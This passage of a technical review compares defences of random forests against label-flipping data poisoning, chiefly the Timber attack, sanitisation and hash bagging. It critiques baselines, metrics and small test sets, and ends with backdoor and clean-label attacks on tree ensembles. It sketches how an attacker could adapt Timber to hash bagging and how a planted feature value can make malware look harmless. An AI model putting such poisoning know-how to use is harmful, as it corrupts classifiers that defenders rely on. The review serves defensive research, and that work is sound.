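| | Early stopping | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Spambase | Timber | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| | Early stopping | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Breast-Cancer | Timber | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | Early stopping | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
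| Average | | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Without a defence, the attacks lower F1 by 0.31 on average, and each defence recovers slightly less than half of that. The Breast-Cancer dataset improves these averages, and when it is excluded, F1 still falls by 0.21 with either defence.

Sanitisation does better on Musk2, and bagging does better on Spambase. On Wine, each defence is ahead by 0.01 under one of the attacks, a difference of about five wines in a test set with about 325 positives. Bagging is also slightly ahead on Breast-Cancer, but that test set has only 114 examples. Calzavara and colleagues report one score per combination and no variation between repeated runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

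On Musk2, the forest still detects musks poorly after the Timber attack, even with the better of the two defences. The F1 and accuracy scores together imply that the undefended forest finds about 25% of the musks in the test set, compared with about 40% with sanitisation and about 36% with bagging. Accuracy changes little, rising from 88% to 90% with sanitisation and to 89% with bagging.

The sanitised forests score almost the same under both attacks. On Wine, the undefended scores differ by 0.12 and the sanitised scores by 0.02. On Spambase, the sanitised forests score 0.78 under both attacks. The sanitiser's own mistakes may therefore account for part of the remaining damage. Spambase mixes word frequencies with the lengths of runs of capital letters, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling the features. Without rescaling, long runs of capitals would dominate the distances. Running the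 sanitiser on unaltered labels would show how much damage it does by itself.

### How much of the positive class the attacker relabelled

A 10% budget can relabel a larger share of the positive class when that class is smaller. The next table compares this share with the damage Timber causes. On every dataset, as on Musk2, only one choice of positive class fits the published scores.

| Dataset | Positive class, share of data | Positive labels flipped | F1 lost, no defence | F1 lost, better defence |
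|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 15% | 65% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Wine | 25% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Spambase | 39% | 26% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Breast-Cancer | 63% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The datasets rank in the same order by remaining damage as by the share of positive labels flipped. Calzavara and colleagues instead attribute the recovery on Breast-Cancer to classes that are easy to separate, which should help any defence. A tree with a single split reaches an F1 score of 0.95 on that dataset. Both explanations fit, and four datasets are too few to choose between them. Wine gives some reason to doubt that easy separation is enough, since its forest has the highest clean score of the four and still loses at least 0.14 with either defence. However, a single split may do much worse on Wine than the full forest. Flipping the same share of the positive class on every dataset would help to distinguish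 the two explanations.

On Musk2, the attack leaves only about 286 of the 814 training musks correctly labelled. Both defences depend on local majorities, so neither could be expected to restore the clean score. Both still improved on the undefended forest, which suggests that the flips were uneven and left some regions where most labels were correct.

A defender who knew the true share of musks might do better by lowering the threshold for predicting "musk" below 50%. This defender could easily notice the attack, because it lowers the share of positive labels in the training set from 15% to about 5%. If 65% of musk labels were flipped at random, a region divided equally between musks and other molecules would have 17.5% positive labels, so lowering the threshold to 17.5% would undo much of the damage. Timber doesn't choose labels at random, so the correction would be imperfect, and nobody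 appears to have tested it against this attack.

### Small forests and flips fitted to them

Tuning was limited to forests of 2 to 15 trees. It selected 15 for Spambase, 14 for Wine and Breast-Cancer, and 7 for Musk2, so on three datasets the choice was at or next to the upper limit. Larger forests might have scored better even before the attack. The forests also did not use bootstrap sampling.

Bagging's 40 forests of 15 trees contain 600 trees, each grown on a sample of the data, while the undefended forest on Spambase has 15 trees, each grown on all of it. Some of bagging's benefit may therefore come from the extra trees and from the sampling, which an ordinary random forest already uses. Measuring what hash bagging adds would require comparing it with an undefended forest that has bootstrap sampling and a similar number of trees.

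Timber also tailors its flips to particular trees. Bagging raised accuracy on Spambase by nine points against Timber, from 81% to 90%, while Anisetti and colleagues' ensemble of three forests raised it by only 1.4 points against random flips at the same rate. The undefended forest had lost more accuracy to Timber, so there was more to recover. But a flip that does the most harm to one set of trees may do less to another, so any change to the trees could weaken the attack. Retraining the undefended forest with a different random seed would show how much of the gain comes from changing the trees alone.

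### What the defender and the attacker knew

The defender's settings were those with the highest F1 score on a validation set. The paper doesn't state where this set came from or whether its labels were clean. Calzavara and colleagues describe the result as the best possible setting for the defender, which fits clean labels better than poisoned ones.

Whether the validation labels were poisoned matters most on Musk2. Suppose 65% of the musks in the validation set also had the wrong label. A perfect model would find every musk, but 65% of them would count as false positives, and its F1 score would be 2 × 35 / (2 × 35 + 65) = 0.52. A model that had learned all the wrong labels would score 1. The grid search would then favour settings that preserved the attack. If the validation labels were clean, the defender had trusted data, which most of the defences tested elsewhere do without, and could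 also have trained on it.

The choice of score also slightly favours the defender, because Timber picks flips that lower accuracy while the grid search picks settings that raise F1. On Musk2, the early-stopping variant left accuracy at 88%, the same as Timber, but lowered F1 further, so an attacker who targeted F1 directly could probably do more damage.

Both attacks choose which labels to flip using the undefended forest, and the defences come afterwards, so the attacker does not plan for either defence. This part of the test is therefore not a white-box attack by the stricter definition of Bena and colleagues. The benefits in the table are probably higher than a defender would get against an attacker who expected sanitisation and flipped the labels of neighbouring points together so that they matched.

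Adapting Timber to hash bagging also looks feasible, because the hash is fixed and an attacker who knows it can work out which forests receive each label. If 40 forests on Musk2 each had a separate 2.5% of the data, testing a flip would mean regrowing parts of seven trees trained on 132 examples each, instead of about 5,280. Choosing which labels to flip would be harder, since changing one forest out of 40 alters the final vote only where the lead is narrow. Many flips would appear to have no effect, so a greedy search would have little to guide it until it had made several.

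No certificate covers these attacks. Even a unanimous vote of 40 forests trained on separate data is certified against at most 20 flips, while the attack makes 45 on Breast-Cancer and more than 500 on Musk2. The recovery on Breast-Cancer was measured against only two attacks, so another set of 45 flips could still defeat the defence.

### The missing scores without an attack

Calzavara and colleagues don't report how either defence performs on unaltered labels, so the test can't show how much performance a defender would lose without an attack. The poisoned scores give only a rough limit. If bagging does at least as well on clean labels as on poisoned ones with the same settings, it lowers clean-label F1 by at most 0.06 on Spambase and not at all on Breast-Cancer. By the same reasoning, the loss on Musk2 could be as much as 0.38, which is too wide a limit to be useful.

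In practice, the defender has to choose settings without knowing whether an attack has happened. With clean validation data, the defender could include the undefended forest in the grid and keep it whenever it scored best. Without such data, a setting chosen to repair a 10% attack could change many correct labels in an unpoisoned dataset.

### Later comparisons

When Calzavara and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of only one earlier study that had tested a defence of forests against untargeted poisoning, in which Anisetti and colleagues tested a partitioned ensemble. Shahid and colleagues had also tested a defended forest in 2022. As of October 2026, no later study seems to have compared sanitisation and hash bagging on the same poisoned forests, though the literature is scattered and one could exist.

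The closest comparison is the 2025 study by Bena and colleagues, who tested assignment by hash and assignment by estimated risk under identical attacks. They improved on the Timber test by repeating each experiment five times and by balancing the classes first. Because of the balancing, even their highest poisoning rate, 11%, relabelled only about 22% of the positives.

Bena and colleagues also compared each method with the ensemble that used knowledge of which examples were altered to send them all to one model. On Spambase, the best risk-based method achieved 48% of that ensemble's gain in recall, and the hash achieved 33%. Against the attack that flips positives near the centre of the other class, the figures were 75% and 27%. But both methods divide data among models, and the comparison includes no method that corrects labels. The paper also reports no results for random forests, so it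 doesn't show which of Calzavara and colleagues' two defences suits forests better.

Two other recent papers, *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compare kinds of model instead of defences. In the second, random flips did so little harm to the forests that a defence would have had almost nothing to recover. A useful repeat of the comparison therefore needs an attack that does real damage to a full-sized forest.

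## Why the published results cannot be ranked

The table gives the main results for each defence. For a study that covers several datasets, the figure is an average calculated from the study's results. If the study also gives the score of an undefended model on the same poisoned data, that score follows in brackets. A cell is blank where there is no comparable figure.

| Study and defence | Attacker assumed | Poisoning rates | Datasets | Model defended | Clean-accuracy cost | Result under attack | Published resource use |
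|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2016: at least 50 examples per leaf | random flips | 10–40% | 6 tabular | forest | | 85.5% accuracy at 10% | |
| Wilton and Ye, 2023: negative exponential splits | random flips | 10–40% | 6 two-class | forest | 0.1 points | 91.9% accuracy at 10% (90.8%) | |
| Abellán and colleagues, 2018: credal splits, random s | random label changes | 5–30% | 100 | forest | none (gain of 1.0 point) | 83.7% accuracy at 10% (81.9%) | |
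| Paudice and colleagues, 2018: nearest-neighbour relabelling | chosen flips | up to 20% | 3 two-class | linear classifier | slight | error close to its clean level | |
| Shahid and colleagues, 2022: relabelling from trusted data | random flips | 1–30% | 1 (sensors) | forest | | 91% accuracy at 10% (80%) | |
| Taheri and colleagues, 2019: relabelling (CSD) | flips chosen by clustering | not fixed | 3 (Android apps) | neural network | | 95–98.5% accuracy | |
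| Anisetti and colleagues, 2022: 3 to 21 partitioned forests | random flips | 10–35% | 4 balanced | forest | 0.9 to 3.1 points | 87.3% accuracy at 10% with 3 forests (86.2%) | 45 s of CPU time and 3.75 GB (25 s and 1 GB) |
| Calzavara and colleagues, 2024: nearest-neighbour relabelling | flips chosen by Timber | 10% | 4 | forest | | F1 of 0.77 (0.60) | |
| Calzavara and colleagues, 2024: hash bagging | flips chosen by Timber | 10% | 4 | forest | | F1 of 0.78 (0.60) | |
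| Bena and colleagues, 2025: risk-based ensemble | flips chosen by distance | 2–11% | 1 balanced | probably a single tree | | recall 0.020 above the undefended model | 6.2 s (0.087 s) |
| Levine and Feizi, 2020: certified vote | any change | | 3 (images) | neural network | | half of MNIST images certified against 448 changes | |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, 2026: certified vote | any label flips | | CIFAR-10 | neural network | | up to 26.5% more flips than the older certificate | |
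| Drews and colleagues, 2019: certificate for one tree | added examples | about 0.5% | MNIST digits 1 and 7 | tree of depth 3 | none | 52 of 100 images certified | 32 s and 1,650 MB per image |
| Meyer and colleagues, 2021: certificate for one tree | any label flips | 0.05–1% | 4 | tree of depth 1 or 2 | none | 71.5–95% of predictions certified at 0.1% | up to 5,200 s and 60 GB per prediction |

Results are missing for different reasons. Ghosh and colleagues set the same minimum leaf size in all their forests, so they have no ordinary forest for comparison. Bena and colleagues report scores for defended models only after an attack. So do Calzavara and colleagues, who also time their attacks but not the two defences. Missing times matter little for defences that use larger leaves or new split criteria, because these need about as much computation as an ordinary forest. They matter more for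 relabelling, where the search for neighbours can take longer than training.

Even the filled cells cannot be ranked, because the methods were tested under different conditions. A neural network with thousands of trusted labels has the highest accuracy, and forests tested on 100 datasets of varying difficulty have the lowest.

### Random and chosen flips

On Spambase with 10% of the labels flipped, 21 partitioned forests scored 90.5% in the experiments of Anisetti and colleagues, and hash bagging scored 90% in those of Calzavara and colleagues. These scores are close, but the undefended forest scored 91.7% in the first experiment and 81% in the second, so the partitioned forests did slightly worse than no defence, while hash bagging did nine points better.

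Much of the difference between published results comes from the attack used. A score under random flips is an average over many harmless sets of flips and a few harmful ones, whereas Timber searches for a harmful set. The two kinds of result are hard to compare, because a defence can do well on average but badly in the worst case.

The damage from targeted label flipping also depends on how the attacker chooses which labels to flip. In experiments by Bena and colleagues, flipping the positives nearest the boundary between the classes lowered recall by 16.9% on average, and flipping those nearest the centre of the other class lowered it by 14.1%.

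### Poisoning rates that barely overlap

Anisetti and colleagues test poisoning rates from 10% to 35%, while Calzavara and colleagues test none above 10%. The choice of range can reverse a ranking. Averaged over Anisetti and colleagues' four datasets and six poisoning rates, 21 partitioned forests are 5.3 points more accurate than a single forest, and three are 3.9 points more accurate (calculated from the paper's tables). At 10% alone, three forests are 1.2 points more accurate than the single forest, and 21 are 0.4 points less accurate.

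Calzavara and colleagues call the higher poisoning rates unrealistic. Anisetti and colleagues defend their choice of a simple attacker by noting that most cyberattacks are unsophisticated, but this concerns attackers' skill rather than how many labels they can reach. Neither paper has data on the rates in real attacks. The rates probably vary a great deal, since one rogue mailbox supplies a tiny share of a large provider's reports, while a dishonest contractor could label most of a small dataset.

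### Accuracy on balanced data, F1 on unbalanced data

Class balance affects both accuracy and F1, even when the model's error rate on each class stays the same. Suppose a model finds 80% of the positives and correctly rejects 95% of the negatives. On balanced data, its accuracy is 87.5% and its F1 score is 0.86. On data with 15.4% positives, the share of musks in Musk2, its accuracy rises to 92.7% and its F1 score falls to 0.77. Ranking these two results by accuracy therefore gives the opposite order to ranking them by F1.

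The measure also determines how harmful an attack appears. Bena and colleagues report three measures for the same undefended models, averaged here over both datasets.

| Measure | Clean | Poisoned, average over all rates and both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Precision | 0.915 | 0.921 |

Precision improves slightly because a model trained on too few positive labels predicts "positive" less often, and is right a little more often when it does. Bena and colleagues judge their defence by recall alone. Recall suits cases where the attacker wants to hide spam or malware, but a defence could raise it just by predicting "positive" more often, which would lower precision.

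### Three versions of Musk2

Three of the studies use Musk2, and each prepares it differently. The numbers of flips and the shares of musks relabelled are calculated from the class counts.

| | Calzavara and colleagues | Anisetti and colleagues | Bena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples used | 6,598 | 2,034 | 2,034 |
| Training examples | about 5,280 | 1,628 | 1,525 |
| Musks among them | about 814 | 810 | 765 |
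| Labels flipped at a 10% rate | about 528 | 163 | 152 |
| Share of musks relabelled | 65% | about 10% | 20% |
| Clean accuracy of the undefended model | 96% | 91.9% | 93.1% |
| Accuracy of always predicting "not musk" | about 85% | 49% | 50% |

All three attacks could accurately be described as having "a 10% poisoning rate on Musk2", although one relabels more than six times as many musks as another. Balancing the classes removes more than 4,500 non-musks but leaves the number of musks almost unchanged. At the same poisoning rate, the attacker can then change fewer labels, so a one-class attack can relabel far fewer of the musks.

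Another complication affects every version of Musk2. Anisetti and colleagues describe its examples as different shapes of 141 molecules, or about 47 shapes per molecule. A random split puts shapes of the same molecule in both the training and the test set, and none of the three papers mentions splitting the data by molecule. A forest may therefore classify a test shape correctly because it was trained on other shapes of the same molecule. Neighbouring shapes of one molecule also share a true label, which probably makes flipped labels easier to outvote than in data without near-copies.

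The papers even describe Spambase differently. Anisetti and colleagues and Bena and colleagues report 4,061 emails, 2,788 spam and 1,813 not, but those counts add up to 4,601, the total that Calzavara and colleagues report. The first two papers have probably also swapped the class names, because the positive class that Calzavara and colleagues attack makes up 39% of the data, which matches the 1,813. The swap hardly affects random flips in a balanced dataset, but Bena and colleagues flip only one class, so it is unclear whether their attacker relabelled spam or ordinary mail.

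### Small test sets and few runs

A test set is a sample, so the accuracy measured on it has a sampling error. For a true accuracy p and n independent test examples, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The retinopathy test set has 216 examples, and the undefended forest classified 69.9% of them correctly. The standard error is √(0.699 × 0.301 / 216) = 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 76%. The next table lists the standard errors for the other test sets, calculated with the same formula.

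| Test set | Examples | Clean accuracy (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinopathy | 216 | 69.9 | 3.1 |
| Musk2, balanced | 406 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
| Spambase, balanced | 725 | 94.9 | 0.8 |
| Android malware | 2,901 | 98.8 | 0.2 |
| Breast-Cancer, in the Timber test | 114 | 96 | 1.8 |

Comparing two models on the same test set is more precise than these figures suggest, because only the examples on which the models disagree affect the difference in accuracy. If two forests disagree on 10% of the retinopathy examples, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.10 / 216), or 2.2 points. At a 10% poisoning rate, three partitioned forests beat the single forest on this dataset by 0.5 points, or one test example.

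Averaging over repeated runs reduces the variation from random flips and from training new trees, but if every run uses the same test examples, the sampling error from that test set remains. Anisetti and colleagues list one test set per dataset with fixed class counts, which suggests that they split each dataset only once.

They also describe their accuracies as averages of five runs, but the printed numbers fit three. With three forests and unaltered labels, for example, retinopathy accuracy is 68.827%. That equals 446 correct answers out of 648, or three runs of 216 answers each. Five runs would give 1,080 answers, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,080 produces that percentage. Results on the other three datasets show the same pattern. This makes the averages less precise than five runs would, but not wrong.

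The other studies have similar limits. Bena and colleagues repeat each experiment five times, Calzavara and colleagues report one score per combination, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* uses a single random seed. At an accuracy of about 70%, a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 8,400 test examples.

### The missing baselines

Anisetti and colleagues compare the partitioned ensemble only with a single forest at standard settings. An ensemble of 21 forests has 21 times as many trees, grows each tree on a much smaller sample, and splits the examples into disjoint parts. Any of these differences could account for its robustness.

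Extra trees alone probably explain little. If trees vote independently and the vote is close, the share voting for a class has a standard deviation of about five points in a forest of 100 trees, so adding more would steady only the closest votes. In the Timber test, the undefended forest on Musk2 has seven trees, which gives a standard deviation of 19 points, so the number of trees could matter much more there.

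Smaller samples are a more serious alternative explanation for the ensemble's accuracy under attack. On Musk2, each of the 21 forests receives about 78 training examples, and the bootstrap sample for each tree contains about 49 different ones. A single forest of 2,100 trees, each grown from about 50 random draws from the full training set, would match the ensemble in the number of trees and in the examples per tree, leaving the disjoint parts as the only major difference. If both were equally accurate under attack, the partition itself would add nothing to accuracy.

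The same experiment should include a forest with larger leaves. None of these baselines needs new software, and forests train on the three smaller datasets in a fraction of a second.

The study by Bena and colleagues is the only one here with a baseline model trained without the altered examples. This baseline shows how much performance a perfect detector would restore.

### Whether a common experiment makes sense

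Anisetti and colleagues compare nine earlier studies of poisoned random forests with their own.

| Subject of the study | Attacker alters | Goal | Examples attacked | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of Things, 2020 | labels | untargeted | random | none |
| Android malware (Taheri and colleagues) | labels | untargeted | chosen | relabelling |
| Spam filtering, 2021 | labels | targeted | chosen | none |
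| Reliability of models, 2021 | features | untargeted | random | none |
| Network intrusion, 2021 | features | untargeted | random | none |
| Mobile crowdsensing, 2021 | features | untargeted | random | none |
| Several fields, 2022 | labels | untargeted | random and chosen | none |
| Activity sensors (Shahid and colleagues) | labels | untargeted | chosen | relabelling |
| Malware detection, 2022 | labels | untargeted | random | none |

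Seven of the nine studies test no defence, and only one covers more than one field. The attack categories are also open to dispute. The spam-filtering study is listed here as targeted, but Calzavara and colleagues take their Entropy and K-Medoids attacks from it and treat both as untargeted. Bena and colleagues add the term "semi-targeted" for attacks on one class and acknowledge that the boundaries are not always clear.

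Anisetti and colleagues conclude that an experimental comparison with earlier defences would be "meaningless" because their attacker picks examples at random, their defence changes the model instead of the data, and they use other datasets. These are good reasons not to compare the published numbers, but much weaker reasons not to run a new experiment, because an experimenter can give every defence the same dataset and the same attack. The experimenter can also compare a defence that changes labels with one that changes the model, since both produce a classifier that can be scored on the same test set.

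Calzavara and colleagues ran such an experiment with one defence of each kind, and relabelling did better on Musk2 while hash bagging did better on Spambase. In 2025, Bena and colleagues, all of whom had worked on the partitioned ensemble, used its assignment by hash as a baseline against a different attacker. The strongest remaining objection is that defences that need trusted labels have an advantage over those that don't, but the experimenter could give the same trusted labels to every method, including an undefended forest that simply trains on them.

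A shared experiment would also need an agreed standard of success. Anisetti and colleagues call their ensemble adequate protection against random flips, while Calzavara and colleagues cite their study as evidence that performance degrades even with the defence. Both descriptions fit the results. On Musk2 at a 35% poisoning rate, the ensemble of 21 forests loses 6.8 points of accuracy but remains 11.9 points more accurate than the single forest.

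### Targeted, clean-label and backdoor attacks

All the tests of defended forests in the comparison table use label flips meant to lower overall performance or performance on one class. Less work covers attacks that change particular predictions chosen by the attacker. Calzavara and colleagues describe such attacks on tree ensembles as little studied and leave them for future work, as do Anisetti and colleagues.

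The existing results on backdoors are worrying because a forest that resists label flips can still be vulnerable to backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, which tests no defences, found that a random forest resisted random label flips better than logistic regression and a linear support vector machine did. But when 5% of the MNIST training images contained a backdoor, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered test images against the forest, compared with 98.6% against logistic regression and 99.6% against the support vector machine.

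Boosted trees are vulnerable too. *CatBack* (2025) describes backdoors for tables that mix numbers and categories, and tests them on XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. It reports pairs of results that appear to be clean accuracy and attack success. On two datasets, attacks on XGBoost succeeded 93.6% to 99.1% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, and more than 99% of the time at 10%. Clean accuracy differed by no more than about 0.3 points between those rates.

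In a clean-label attack, the attacker changes features but leaves every label correct. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Pleiter and colleagues achieved strong backdoors against XGBoost, including a clean-label version. To see how a tree can learn such a backdoor, suppose a node holds 50 harmless programs and 50 malicious ones that the other features can't separate, and the attacker has given 20 of the harmless ones an unusual feature value. Splitting on that value produces a pure group of 20 and a Gini gain of 0.125, so the training algorithm may choose that split. The attacker can later add the same value to malware to make it look harmless.

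Malware detection suits this attack because outsiders can submit harmless programs, which an analyst will label correctly. The XGBoost results suggest that boosted malware detectors could be vulnerable, but they don't measure how easily an attacker could add such a value to a working program.

The forest defences would probably differ in how well they handled backdoors. Nearest-neighbour relabelling might correct the labels in the MNIST attack, since a small white square barely changes the distance between images and most neighbours would still have the right label. It would have no wrong labels to correct in a clean-label attack. Partitioning the 8,000 training images among 21 forests would give each about 381 images, around 19 of them with the trigger, so every forest could learn the same backdoor and the vote wouldn't remove it. Requiring at least 50 examples per leaf would stop those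 forests from isolating their 19 triggered images in a leaf of their own, but a single forest trained on all 400 triggered images could still isolate them.

These are predictions, and none of the studies in the comparison table tests them on a forest. Bena and colleagues list 11 earlier defences that change the model, two of them designed specifically for backdoors. One fine-tunes a backdoored model that handles images and text, and the other trains an ensemble of different model architectures on raw samples such as images. A third method on the list adapts the training of neural networks to address backdoors and other targeted attacks. Several of the general voting methods on the list could use forests as voters.

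### Benchmarks

A benchmark would fix the data, attacks and measures in advance, but the available ones cover only part of the problem. TabularBench, which *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* describes as a standard test of robustness on tabular data, covers evasion but not poisoning. An older benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues covers backdoors and targeted poisoning. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, it showed that an attack's success can change substantially with the training procedure, model and dataset.

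Anisetti and colleagues planned their own benchmark, with targeted and backdoor attacks and different hash functions. Much of the material for a benchmark is already public, including the code for Timber and the data from both ensemble studies. Anyone building one with Musk2 would still have to settle the class balance and keep all the shapes of each molecule together in either the training data or the test data.
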